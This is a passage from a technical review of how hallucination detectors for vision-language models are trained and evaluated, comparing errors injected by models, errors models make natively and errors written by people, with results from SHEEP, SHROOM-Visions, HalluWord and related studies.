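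On AMBER, a separate set of 1,004 images to describe, the explanations lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 33.3% to 20.5% for LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the share fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%, while the bare request to try again raised it to 64.4%.

### When the label is wrong

Editing correct text does not guarantee that the result is false. In a negation example from Fu and colleagues, "A soldier" becomes "A soldier has no sword in hand", which is true of most photographs of soldiers. An editor without the image cannot tell that the new sentence is true, and comparing it with the original caption does not help if the caption never mentions a sword. A judge trained on such sentences as examples of errors is penalised when it correctly accepts them.

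The program can also label too many words. Another example in Fu and colleagues' prompts changes "a Rouen duck that is brown" to "two Rouen ducks that are brown", and "It is facing" to "They are facing". Only the number of ducks is wrong, but a word-by-word comparison also marks "ducks", "They" and both uses of "are". These grammatical changes are still needed, because without them the text would contradict itself and a judge could find the error without the image.

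Text assumed to be correct can also contain errors. HalluScope's first check compares an answer's result with the known one, so an answer could pass with the right total price for three apples but the wrong colour for the tablecloth. Unless a later filter caught this error, it would remain unmarked next to the injected ones, and the judge would learn not to flag it.

HalluScope prompts Gemini to vary the error types. This makes sense for inserting errors, but HalluScope uses the same instruction for marking native errors, which are already in the answer. If an answer contains only counting errors, following this instruction would produce wrong labels.

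Three people reviewed the labels on 100 HalluScope test answers. Each reviewer accepted the labels on 76% to 80% of the answers, and at least two of the three accepted them on 86%. Answers have between four and five marked spans on average, so the error rate per span is probably lower than the rate per answer.

### Implausible errors and traces of style

An implausible error can be poor training material even when it is correctly labelled, because a judge can reject "The lemon is purple" without using the image. HalLoc borrows properties from other objects in the same image, which only partly reduces this problem because a property that is plausible for one object may be absurd for another.

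Native errors also depend on one another. A model that invents a banana may then describe its colour and position, whereas errors inserted separately are unrelated. *ZINA* (2026) addresses this with 20,000 synthetic samples from a graph-based method that models dependencies between error types. It combines them with 6,900 answers from twelve models, which 211 people annotated.

Even plausible edits can carry traces of the model that wrote them, such as words it uses often or a typical number of errors. HalluScope's training answers contain 5.1 marked spans on average, partly because Gemini had to insert at least three types of error in each. A judge trained on these answers may learn to predict several errors in every answer.

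One way to look for such traces is to measure perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for HaluCheck, an image-free dataset of errors injected into text and into records of AI agents' actions. In Chinese, edited and clean texts had almost the same perplexity (16.74 and 16.67). In English the figures were 12.14 and 11.05, which Qiu and colleagues also consider close. But perplexity averages over the whole text, and most words are unchanged. If one token in ten was new and accounted for the whole English difference, the new tokens would be about 2.6 times less probable than the ones they replaced, which a detector might be able to exploit.

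### Using several generators

A judge trained on errors from a single model can mistake that model's habits for signs of error. Qiu and colleagues therefore used three open models from different families: Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each inserted errors of varying kind and subtlety into a share of the source texts. All three models then scored every sample, and a sample stayed in the dataset only if all three scores passed a threshold. People who checked 100 samples from each part of the dataset found about 98% of the edits to ordinary texts valid, compared with 92% of the edits to English agent records and 84% of the edits to Chinese ones.

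Using several generators makes it harder for a detector to learn one model's patterns, but the errors are still synthetic. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 HaluCheck pairs, and both improved on held-out HaluCheck texts. On tests from other datasets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these tests contain different kinds of error and more complex contexts, which more generators alone would not fix.

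## Errors written by people compared with errors sampled from models

Native and injected errors both reflect the models that produced them, so a test set built from one year's models can poorly represent the errors of the next year's models. People can also write errors on purpose. Mickus and colleagues published SHEEP in August 2026 to find out whether such errors can replace model errors in tests.

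*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of benchmarks for text-only models, sorts errors by origin. Natural errors occur in ordinary outputs, elicited errors occur under conditions arranged to provoke them, and synthetic errors are constructed. It argues that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. The effect of origin is easier to isolate in SHEEP because the same group of annotators marked all the answers and the questions came from the same sources.

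### Three ways of choosing items

SHEEP has 20,000 items, 5,000 each in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The photographs and questions come from HaloQuest and VISaGE, so even the randomly sampled answers contain elicited errors. Five open models generated the answers: Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and InternVL3, MiniCPM-V 4.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL (8 billion each).

| Part | Items per language | Source of the answers |
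|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,300 | 460 random answers from each of the five models |
| Preselected | 2,300 | Model answers chosen by the error type that Gemma 3 predicted |
| Human-written | 400 | 100 originals and 300 translations |

Seven of the researchers wrote the originals, two each for English, French and Italian and one for Chinese. Every answer had to contain an error from one of the four main classes, and the writers aimed to divide their answers equally among the classes. A chart in the writing tool showed them the balance so far. For the photograph of three red apples, a writer who needed a misread-text error could describe the apples correctly and then misstate the price on the tag as £3.

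The error had to be discoverable from the image without a web search, and the rest of the answer had to be coherent. Writers had to imitate the style of a language model but could not use one. The guidelines suggested varying the answer's length from one sentence to a few paragraphs, and sometimes adding Markdown formatting or an opening such as "excellent question!". They also encouraged errors in background objects, spatial relationships and superfluous remarks.

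Models then translated each original into the other three languages, so the 1,600 human-written items contain only 400 distinct answers. People had to check and correct the translations because the model used for French and Italian tended to leave out everything after the first sentence.

Three annotators marked each item. Their instructions described all the answers as the output of a language model, so they were not told that people had written some of them.

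### Agreement and yield

The first two rows of the table give chance-corrected agreement between annotators. The percentages are for the test set and are calculated from the scores that Vázquez and colleagues report for a baseline that marks nothing.

| | Random | Preselected | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether there is an error | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Agreement on its type, if all annotators found one | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
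| English answers with at least one mark | 70.4% | 83.8% | 98.7% |
| French answers with at least one mark | 67.2% | 84.3% | 97.0% |
| Italian answers with at least one mark | 68.7% | 83.5% | 97.5% |
| Chinese answers with at least one mark | 52.0% | 73.6% | 95.2% |

Annotators agreed most on the human-written answers, with agreement of 0.57 on whether there is an error. Mickus and colleagues argue that the increase over model-written answers is within the normal range of variation, since agreement also varies between models, from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3. The increase is smaller than the gap between those two models. But 0.57 is higher than the figure for any of the five models or four languages, so the human-written answers differ from the models' in having clearer errors, as the guidelines intended.

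Human-written errors also provide a rare way to estimate how many errors annotators miss, because every answer should contain one. An agreement value of 0.57 means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 79% of the time. If all annotators were equally good and missed errors independently, each would have missed about 12% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the misses were not independent. All three annotators left 1.3% of the English answers and 4.8% of the Chinese ones unmarked, compared with the roughly 0.2% expected from independent misses. Some errors may have been too subtle, and others may have disappeared in translation. Annotators probably miss at least as many errors in models' answers, because nobody designed those errors to be found.

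Writers also control the type of error directly. They and the annotators disagreed about type mainly over inventions and mischaracterizations, which are hard to tell apart throughout the data. Preselection gives much less control, since misread text and miscounting remained scarce even after Gemma 3 had searched all the models' answers for them.

### The preselecting judge's false alarms and misses

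Preselection raised the share of answers with a mark by 13 to 22 percentage points, depending on the language. The gain was modest because the provocative questions had already made errors common. In both the random and the preselected parts, individual annotators most often made no marks on an answer.

Gemma 3 flagged many error-free answers and missed many errors. Mickus and colleagues found that its false-alarm rate was much higher than the share of human-written answers in which annotators saw no error.

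Gemma 3 also rated its own answers as less likely to contain hallucinations. It was the largest of the five models, so it may have made fewer errors, but a bias towards its own answers would produce the same result.

The same judge, Gemma 3, matched at least one annotator's label on 66% of the human-written answers, compared with 46% to 57% of the models' answers. Human-written errors seem easier to classify for both Gemma 3 and people. The difference is smaller on F1 averaged over the classes, which was 0.50 for human-written answers and 0.40 to 0.46 for the others. Some of the gap in accuracy could come from the different mix of error types.

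### Whether human-written text is recognisable

If people write differently from models, a detector may behave differently on their text for reasons unrelated to the errors. Mickus and colleagues tested for differences in writing by training a logistic regression classifier, which adds up weighted evidence from each feature, to predict where an answer came from. The features were n-grams, short sequences of characters or words, and the classifier had no access to the image. They used five-fold cross-validation, so the classifier that scored each answer had not trained on it.

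The three-way version distinguished between answers from people, models answering VISaGE questions and models answering HaloQuest questions. The F1 for human-written answers was 0.87 in English and 0.74 to 0.77 in the other languages. The two groups of model answers were usually easier to recognise. However, this comparison is weak evidence about style because the two question sets cover different subjects, so a classifier can recognise many VISaGE answers by their subject.

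The six-way version separates the five models from one another and is more informative.

| Source | English | French | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| InternVL3 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

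Human-written text is thus about as recognisable as that of the most distinctive models. The writers did not manage to sound like a typical model, but there is no typical model in this data. People can therefore reasonably be treated as one more source of answers in a test set. In training data, however, their distinctiveness would be a problem because a detector could learn to treat a human style as a sign of error. Almost every human-written answer contains an error, while 30% to 48% of the random test answers have no errors marked.

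A detector called HalluShift++ also gave different results on human-written text. Mickus and colleagues adapted it to run each answer through LLaVA-NeXT and record internal signals for every token, such as the model's confidence and how its attention was distributed. A small network then classified each token as true or false. The last column is calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy in the paper.

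| Part | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct tokens wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 34% |
| Preselected | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Human-written | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 49% |

The detector behaved differently on the preselected and human-written parts despite getting almost the same F1 scores on both. It flagged more of both the errors and the correct text in the human-written answers.

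### Whether the same judges come out ahead

A substitute test set can give different scores from the original as long as it ranks judges in the same order. Mickus and colleagues compared ten judges from the Gemma 3, InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Each judge labelled whole answers with an error type or "no hallucination". Testing the ten judges in four languages gave 40 F1 scores for each source of answers.

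The researchers then computed Pearson's r between scores on human-written answers and scores on each model's answers. Pearson's r is 1 if two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.92 for LLaVA-NeXT, 0.87 for MiniCPM, 0.80 for Gemma 3, 0.77 for InternVL3 and 0.71 for Qwen3-VL.

Human-written answers were the best predictor of scores on three of the five models' answers. MiniCPM's answers were a better predictor for InternVL3 (correlation 0.80), and both Gemma 3's and MiniCPM's were better for Qwen3-VL (0.77 each). Human-written answers are therefore about as good a stand-in for a model's answers as those of another model chosen at random, and often better.

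The test is fairly easy to pass, though. The largest judge had about 19 times as many parameters as the smallest, and large models tend to beat small ones on any set of answers. Pooling the four languages can also raise the correlation if some languages are harder than others for every judge. Neither effect helps someone choose between two judges of similar quality in one language.

### Calibrating a detector on its own model's text

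HalluShift++ accepts a token as correct above a threshold probability. Mickus and colleagues set this threshold using answers from one source at a time and measured the change in F1 on every source.

Human-written answers raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.07, about as much as answers from Gemma 3, InternVL3, MiniCPM or Qwen3-VL. Answers from LLaVA-NeXT lowered F1 on all six sources, by 0.007 to 0.012. LLaVA-NeXT is also the detector's backbone, the model whose internal signals the detector uses. A model probably assigns unusually high probability to its own wording, so a threshold suited to its own text would not work well on other text.

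A gain of 0.05 is small, but missing it matters because F1 was only about 0.2 before calibration. The experiment is a good reason not to calibrate a detector on text from its own backbone. It is a weaker argument for using human-written text, since answers from any of the other four models also avoided the problem.

### SHROOM-Visions: the larger test

SHROOM-Visions 2026 tested the idea with many more detectors. The organisers gave participants 15,102 labelled answers from the random and preselected parts. The 4,898 test answers came from all three parts and included all 1,600 human-written ones. A detector trained on the official data had therefore learned only from models' answers, and the human-written ones tested whether it could also detect errors written by people.

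Between May 10 and July 31, 2026, 27 teams made 623 submissions. Vázquez and colleagues scored the submissions on the correlation measure described earlier, a version of it that also requires the right error type, and IoU.

The best systems averaged 0.58, 0.46 and 0.51 on these measures across the four languages, while most averages over all entrants were below 0.4. TÜRKSAT, a team that trained smaller classifiers to imitate a panel of prompted models, led in English. Ehsan and colleagues' committee of judges led on most measures in the other three languages.

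The table shows the English IoU of selected entrants on each part of the test set.

| Entrant | Random | Preselected | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | 0.444 | 0.464 | 0.551 |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 0.388 | 0.393 | 0.565 |
| Kulakov and colleagues | 0.408 | 0.396 | 0.453 |
| Athar and colleagues | 0.302 | 0.252 | 0.394 |
| L1cache, which used only the text | 0.314 | 0.274 | 0.200 |
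| Baseline that marks nothing | 0.296 | 0.162 | 0.013 |

Strong detectors did better on human-written answers than on model-generated answers, the kind they had trained on. The committee of Ehsan and colleagues scored 0.393 on English answers held back from the training data, almost the same as on the random and preselected test answers. A general difference between the training and test sets is therefore unlikely to explain its score of 0.565 on the human-written test answers.

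The comparison is clearer for answers that contain an error. The detector of Kulakov and colleagues reached an IoU of 0.33 and 0.29 on such answers in its two English development sets, and 0.45 on the human-written part, where nearly every answer has an error. A single error written to be found is apparently easier to locate than the errors models make by themselves.

Athar and colleagues' models scored about 0.51 in development, but their final system scored only 0.315 on the test. The drop is more likely to be due to their development sample, which had only 50 examples, or to the way they combined their models. They name the human-written answers as one possible cause, but their system did best on those answers.

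### Rankings on random and human-written answers

Vázquez and colleagues ranked the entrants separately on each part and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the correlation between the random and human-written parts, with the correlation between the random and preselected parts in brackets.

| Language | Correlation measure | Correlation by error type | IoU |
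|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.802 (0.933) | 0.684 (0.864) | 0.828 (0.941) |
| French | 0.840 (0.831) | 0.801 (0.770) | 0.840 (0.860) |
| Italian | 0.869 (0.893) | 0.847 (0.798) | 0.910 (0.911) |
| Chinese | 0.805 (0.784) | 0.575 (0.667) | 0.734 (0.746) |

The random part is the best available approximation of how models answer these questions. Outside English, human-written answers predicted the ranking on that part about as well as preselected model answers did. In English, human-written answers did clearly worse, although the correlations were still fairly high.

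High correlations over the whole field can hide disagreement among the best entrants, because every part separates very good entrants from very bad ones. Among the ten entrants with the best overall English IoU, the correlation between the random and human-written ranks is only about 0.37. The correlation by error type is about 0.76 among the top ten. Some of this reordering is probably due to chance, since even the English winner's plausible ranks ranged from first to tenth.

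Other changes in rank have a clearer cause. On the Chinese human-written answers, TÜRKSAT came second on the correlation by error type, with 0.531. On the random answers it scored 0.487, barely above the 0.480 that a system would get for marking nothing, and thirteen entrants did better. Almost half of the random Chinese answers have no marked errors, so TÜRKSAT probably lost points by flagging clean answers. This weakness would have had little effect on its score for the human-written answers, because almost none of them are clean.

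### How far human-written errors can replace native ones

Mickus and colleagues conclude that human-written items are a "viable substitute" for benchmarks made from models' answers. The evidence supports this for roughly comparing how well detectors find errors. Human-written items alone are not enough to estimate how often a detector is right in practice, because their errors are easier to find than models' errors and they barely test for false alarms on clean answers.

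A simple remedy for the second problem is to have the same people write correct answers too. This would also improve a check the researchers propose. They suggest that a large gap between a detector's scores on human-written and model-written text probably means the detector relies on misleading patterns. Currently, the gap can also come from the different shares of clean answers. For example, L1cache's IoU was lower on the human-written part than on the random part, but its lead over the baseline was larger.

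The requirement for a single type of error is harder to relax. One invented detail can run through a whole answer, as in the black-sheep example. Human-written answers more often contain exactly one marked span, so they are of little use for testing whether a detector can follow an error through several sentences. Writers could extend errors in this way, but they would lose some of the control that makes their answers useful.

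Translation also limits the evidence, because three-quarters of the human-written answers in each language are corrected machine translations, so their wording comes partly from a model. The four languages also share the same 400 errors. Similar results in French and Italian are therefore not independent confirmations, and an unusual set of errors would affect all four languages.

The human-written answers also depend partly on current models, because their writers studied how language models write and what mistakes they make, then imitated both. If future models make different mistakes, these answers will become outdated too, though perhaps more slowly than text sampled from a particular model. The five models used for comparison had at most 27 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the human-written errors represent those of the strongest models.

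SHROOM-Visions reserved its human-written errors for the test, so their value as training data remains untested. They would be most useful for miscounting and misread text, where writers can supply as many examples as needed without waiting for a model to fail. But 400 originals are few compared with the 28,399 samples in HalluScope, and inserting errors with a model is far cheaper at that scale. A developer who added human-written errors to a training set would also need correct answers from the same writers, or the detector could learn to recognise the writers instead of the errors.

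## Whether a judge works on errors from another source or another model

Developers train a detector on answers from a few models, and often some of the errors in those answers are injected. The detector may then have to check a newer model whose errors are all native. Vázquez and colleagues worry that detectors fitted to a small, fixed set of models learn the quirks of models that soon go out of use.

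According to Belikova and Rykov, scores from different text-only benchmarks are also hard to compare because the benchmarks differ in the unit of text that annotators marked and in how the metric compares those marks. Their study does not test whether a judge works on errors from another source or model.

### Unedited answers from six models

The 9,000 HalluWord test answers described earlier come from a larger collection. Shi and colleagues took 15,341 image-question pairs from five existing datasets and had six models answer each one. Nobody edited the answers, so the models made all the errors themselves. The researchers dropped 177 answers whose errors they could not tie to particular words, which left 91,869 answers with 828,962 labelled words.

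GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude 5.0 Opus labelled the answers separately. Each received the image, the question, the answer and the dataset's reference answer, and listed the false words.

| Labels from the two models | Share of answers | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 83.34% | The researchers kept the labels |
| Partly overlapping | 8.23% | They kept the shared words, and people reviewed the others |
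| Any other disagreement | 8.43% | People reviewed the answer |

The 83% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 57% of the answers contain no false words. If the two models agreed on all of those, they gave identical labels to only about 61% of the answers with an error. Mistakes that both models made also remain in the data. People audited 300 further answers, but only ones in which both models marked some of the same words, so the audit could not reveal errors that both missed.

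The instruction in the labelling prompt was to mark the smallest word that contains each error. For example, if a dog has no collar, only "collar" should be marked in "A dog wears a red collar".

HalluWord splits its data by question, with 13,341 questions for training, 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. All six answers to a question stay in the same split, which keeps a detector from learning the right answer to a test question from another model's reply. However, some images probably appear in both training and testing, because HalluWord uses about 7,600 of HaloQuest's 7,748 questions and many of these share an image.

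### OmniDetect: learning from a teacher that has the answer

Shi and colleagues built the detector OmniDetect from Qwen3.8-27B, an open vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. They added a small layer that gives each word a probability of being false, and trained only this layer and a small set of extra weights in the language model. The training data includes answers from all of the six models except Qwen3.5-4B.

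Training starts with the word labels and the usual cross-entropy loss. The researchers then make two copies of the result, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed and receives the reference answer along with the image, the question and the answer to be checked. The student receives everything except the reference answer, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. This is called distillation. For each word, the loss is

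q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

where q is the teacher's probability that the word is false and p is the student's. Suppose the image shows three apples and the answer says "five". The teacher has the reference answer "three" and gives "five" a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.6. The loss is 0.23, and it falls to zero as the student's probability approaches 0.9. The student can get there only by using the image better, since it never receives the reference. In use, the student works alone.

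Most of the improvement comes from the word labels. With two rounds of ordinary training and no teacher, F1 on the held-out model rose from 52.4% to 63.5%. Replacing the second round with distillation raised it to 64.5%. The finished detector reached 70.2% when it was also given the reference answer. Even with that answer, the detector disagrees with the labels fairly often, either because the error lies outside what the reference covers or because the detector marks different words.

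### Results on the held-out model

The table shows word-level F1 in percent. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the untrained Qwen3.8-27B received only a prompt.

| Detector | Average over five models | Qwen3.5-4B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5 | 65.8 | 4.7 |
| OmniDetect | 70.1 | 64.5 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.4 | 63.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 57.6 | 52.4 | 5.2 |
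| HalluScope-8B | 41.7 | 35.4 | 6.3 |

Training raised OmniDetect's F1 by 12.5 points on the five models whose answers it trained on and by about 12 points on Qwen3.5-4B, whose answers it did not train on, so nearly all of the benefit carried over. OmniDetect still scores 5.6 points lower on Qwen3.5-4B than on the other five. Detectors that trained on none of these answers drop almost as much, which indicates that Qwen3.5-4B's answers are harder to check.

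Part of the remaining gap arises because a high F1 is easier to reach when errors are common. In the test set, 15.6% of the words from LLaVA-1.5 are false, compared with 7.1% of those from Qwen3.5-4B. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false word higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is chance. OmniDetect's AUROC is 96.0% on the five models and 95.2% on Qwen3.5-4B.

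This is good evidence that a detector trained on several models works on another model of the same general kind. A sentence-level judge from 2023, trained on InstructBLIP alone, had already helped filter the answers of two other models. However, the HalluWord test changes only the model. The questions come from the same datasets, the same two models supplied most of the labels, and an older Qwen model was among the five used for training. All six models are small, and their answers are short. It is unknown whether OmniDetect would do as well on long descriptions from a much stronger model.

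GPT-6.1 Sol helped produce the labels, which favours its score in two ways. When it and Claude made the same mistake, that mistake became the label, so GPT-6.1 Sol gains points for repeating it and a correct detector loses points. Its tendencies in choosing which word to mark also shaped the labels. The advantage is limited because GPT-6.1 Sol had the reference answer when labelling but not when tested. OmniDetect benefits in a similar way because it was trained on labels from the same two models.

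### Why HalluScope's score is hard to interpret

HalluScope-8B did much worse than the untrained Qwen3.8-27B, and 46.5% of its training answers contain injected errors. The comparison does not show that injected errors make poor training data for finding native ones, because several other things differ.

HalluScope-8B has less than a third as many parameters as OmniDetect. Shi and colleagues did not test its backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a detector, so their results don't show whether HalluScope's training raised or lowered its score on these answers. Some of its training answers contain injected errors and the rest contain native ones, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of training on injected errors.

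The rule for marking words also affects the score. If a detector recognises that the dog has no collar and marks "a red collar", HalluWord counts one hit and two false alarms, for a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. A detector that identified every error but marked them all this way would get the same scores.

Belikova and Rykov measured how large this effect can be among people. In a text-only dataset with several annotators per answer, they found 376 cases in which one annotator's marks lay entirely inside the others' combined marks and had the same number of spans. Character-level F1 averaged only 0.605 in these cases, although the annotators had marked the same passages. They propose a more lenient measure that gives full credit to a mark inside a reference span. This measure would not help HalluScope here, because HalluScope's marks would be wider than the reference spans.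 The measure is also easy to exploit, since marking one character in each false span earns a perfect score.

HalluScope trained on answers with about five marked spans each, but HalluWord's test answers contain less than one false word on average, and 43% have none. HalluScope may therefore raise many false alarms on HalluWord.

HalluScope carried over to another set of injected errors. Jin and colleagues tested it on the captions of HalLoc, where a different model had inserted errors by a different procedure. HalluScope-8B's marks covered 89.1% of these errors, compared with 69.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.2% for its untrained backbone. But coverage is a form of recall, so a judge that marks a lot tends to score higher. If the benefit of training on injected errors did not carry over to native ones, we would expect high coverage of injected errors and a low F1 on native ones, but differences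 in marking would produce the same pattern.

### Reusing a probe on another model

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the internal vectors of the model that wrote the answer. Running it takes much less compute than running a second large model. But each model arranges its vectors differently, and even their length can differ, so a probe trained on one model cannot be used on another. Training a new probe requires new labels.

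Shi and colleagues avoid the new labels with a method called OmniProbe.

1. They train a probe on LLaVA-1.5's vectors, using the labels for LLaVA-1.5's answers, and then freeze it.
2. They take unlabelled answers from the new model and run the same text through LLaVA-1.5. Every word then has two vectors, one from each model.
3. They fit a linear map from the new model's vectors to LLaVA-1.5's.
4. In use, the map converts the new model's vectors, and the frozen probe reads the result. LLaVA-1.5 is no longer needed.

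The map W is the one that minimises

Σ ‖W(u − μ_u) − (z − μ_z)‖² + λ‖W‖²

where u is a word's vector in the new model, z is the same word's vector in LLaVA-1.5 after compression to 256 numbers, and μ_u and μ_z are the averages of these vectors. The last term keeps the map's weights small so that it does not fit noise.

The next table compares the F1 scores, in percent, of OmniProbe and a probe of the same type that had labels for the new model's own answers.

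| Model that wrote the answers | Probe with its own labels | OmniProbe, labels from LLaVA-1.5 only |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 53.1 | 47.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Not tested | 47.8 |

The loss is small for two of the models and large for GLM-4.6V-Flash. On that model OmniProbe found more of the false words than the model's own probe (66% against 60%), but its precision was 31%, compared with 49%. The threshold probably explains part of this. Shi and colleagues chose it on LLaVA-1.5's answers, where false words are more than twice as common, and then used it unchanged. A few hundred labelled answers from the new model might be enough to set a better threshold.

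The same method does far better on injected errors. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment on part of HalLoc, where all six models process the same prepared texts. F1 averaged 84.9% over all 30 combinations of source and target model. On HalluWord's native errors, each source model's average was between 49% and 54%. Some of this gap may exist because false words are much more common in parts of HalLoc than in HalluWord.

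Another likely reason is that the model reading an inserted word would often have assigned it a low probability, whereas a native error is a word the model itself sampled and so usually had a fairly high one. If this is right, injected errors produce stronger internal signs than native errors do. The experiment does not test transfer between the two, because the researchers trained separate probes for each dataset, but it does show that a score on injected errors can greatly overestimate how well a probe will do on native ones.

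Internal signals can also reflect something other than the error, such as a word's position in the caption. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, examined seven training-free scores computed from a model's output probabilities, internal vectors or attention while it writes a caption. They also tested a baseline that uses only a word's position, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. The baseline's AUROC averaged 79.7% over six models, compared with 81.3% for the best of the seven scores.

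They then compared the effect of deleting the sentences before an object with that of replacing them with uninformative text, which barely changes the object's position. For the two scores based on attention, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the drop. With a prompt that led to earlier hallucinations, the scores that depended on position fell almost to chance.

A trained probe could learn the same shortcut, and a test set with answers of the same length and style would not expose it. Developers can check for this by scoring a position-only baseline on the same answers and by testing the probe on answers whose errors come early.

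### When machine style counts as a sign of falsehood

Injected errors create a similar shortcut if a model wrote all the false examples and people wrote all the true ones. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) studied this with news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh. Their true articles are originals from news sites, and their false ones are versions that a language model rewrote to include errors. They trained text classifiers to separate the two without a source to check against.

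The classifiers seemed to transfer well. Their macro F1 was between 0.82 and 0.88 on a test set of 290 true articles, plus 290 false stories that a fact-checking organisation had collected. The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rewrite the true Russian articles without changing any facts. The table shows how often two of the classifiers, ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, flagged each kind of Russian article as false.

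| Article | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by people | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| True, rewritten by a model | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96.2% |
| False, rewritten by a model | 98.6% | 89.3% |

ReMBERT flagged every machine-written true article, so its verdicts on such text are almost useless for judging truth. mDeBERTa was less affected but still flagged more than half of them. Both classifiers also separated true from false human-written articles. Style may explain some of that too, because circulating rumours differ from newspaper articles in source and tone as well as in truth.

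A judge of vision-language models has to assess machine-written text all the time, so a classifier like ReMBERT would be useless for the task. The corresponding risk is that the judge learns to recognise the editor, the model that inserted the errors. Aristombayeva and colleagues' control suggests that the editor could also rewrite correct answers without changing their meaning, for instance turning "There are three apples on the table" into "Three apples are on the table". If the training data labels these rewrites as correct, the editor's style no longer predicts the label.

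### A case in which injected errors did transfer

A detector trained on errors injected by one model can still detect errors injected by others. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model alter sentences in human-written peer reviews of scientific papers so that the reviews misstated the papers. They then trained text-only detectors on the resulting reviews. When other models inserted the errors in the test set, detection F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors had not relied much on patterns specific to the model that altered the training reviews.

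Another test used native errors, which human reviewers had made themselves. Annotators checked 1,161 reviews from a conference that was not in the training data and found 20 genuine errors. The best detector, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, found all 20. No model had edited these reviews, so the detector could not have found the errors by recognising traces of a model's edits.

The result rests on only 20 errors, and a detector that finds 86% of errors in the long run would find all 20 in a random sample of that size about 5% of the time. The detector also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without an error. If each error was in a different review, that is about 252 false alarms, and only 7% of its flags were right. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

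Here, the detector's recall transferred to real reviews, but its precision did not. About half of the reviews in the injected test data contain an error, compared with fewer than 2% of real reviews, so the detector's threshold was unsuited to real reviews. The task also differs from checking an image because the evidence is text. A detector that compares texts well may have less need for realistic training errors than one that has to count partly hidden objects.

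### Adding synthetic examples to real ones

The SHROOM-Visions competition provides a more direct test on images. Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, trained a 4-billion-parameter detector on the competition's native errors, with and without synthetic examples. A 397-billion-parameter model produced about 67,500 synthetic examples in four languages by describing images, inserting errors into its descriptions and listing the changes.

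The table shows the competition's two correlation measures, averaged over languages, on data that Schwartz held back for validation.

| Training data | Correlation | Correlation by error type |
|---|---|---|
| Native errors only | 0.451 | 0.379 |
| Native and synthetic errors | 0.457 | 0.388 |

The plain correlation rose in English and French and fell slightly in Italian and Chinese. On the competition's hidden test set, the best detector with synthetic data scored 0.454, compared with 0.457 for an earlier version without it. The correlation by error type improved by about 0.01. Schwartz trained each version only once, and differences of this size could be due to chance. Generating the examples took about 363 GPU-hours, roughly 90 times as much as training the detector.

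The synthetic examples may have helped so little because they had the wrong mix of errors. Mischaracterizations make up 38% to 44% of the native spans but at most 6% of the synthetic ones, while the "other" class rises from 3% to 6% of the native spans to about 28% of the synthetic ones. Misread text and miscounting, the scarce classes for which injection is most useful, were also underrepresented in the synthetic examples. Some labels are probably inaccurate too, because in about 41% of the examples the number of differences between the two descriptions did not match the number of changes the model listed. The experiment is weak evidence against synthetic data in general, but it shows that adding a large amount does not guarantee an improvement.

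### What to combine, and the missing experiment

The evidence favours training mainly on errors that several models actually made. HalluWord shows that labels for five models help almost as much on a sixth, so a developer does not need to label every new model's answers from scratch. Adding some answers from the newest available models would make the training data more like the answers the detector will have to check.

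Injected errors are best kept for error types that native answers lack, such as miscounts and misread signs. The developer should decide how many of each type to add before generating them, and use more than one editor. Each editor should also produce faithful rewrites, labelled correct. The mixture also needs unedited correct answers, in a proportion closer to everyday use than the error-rich datasets provide. All sources need the same marking rule, or the detector will learn to mark one word in some kinds of answer and a whole phrase in others. The developer should set the threshold using native answers with a realistic share of errors. No study has established the best ratio of native to injected errors.

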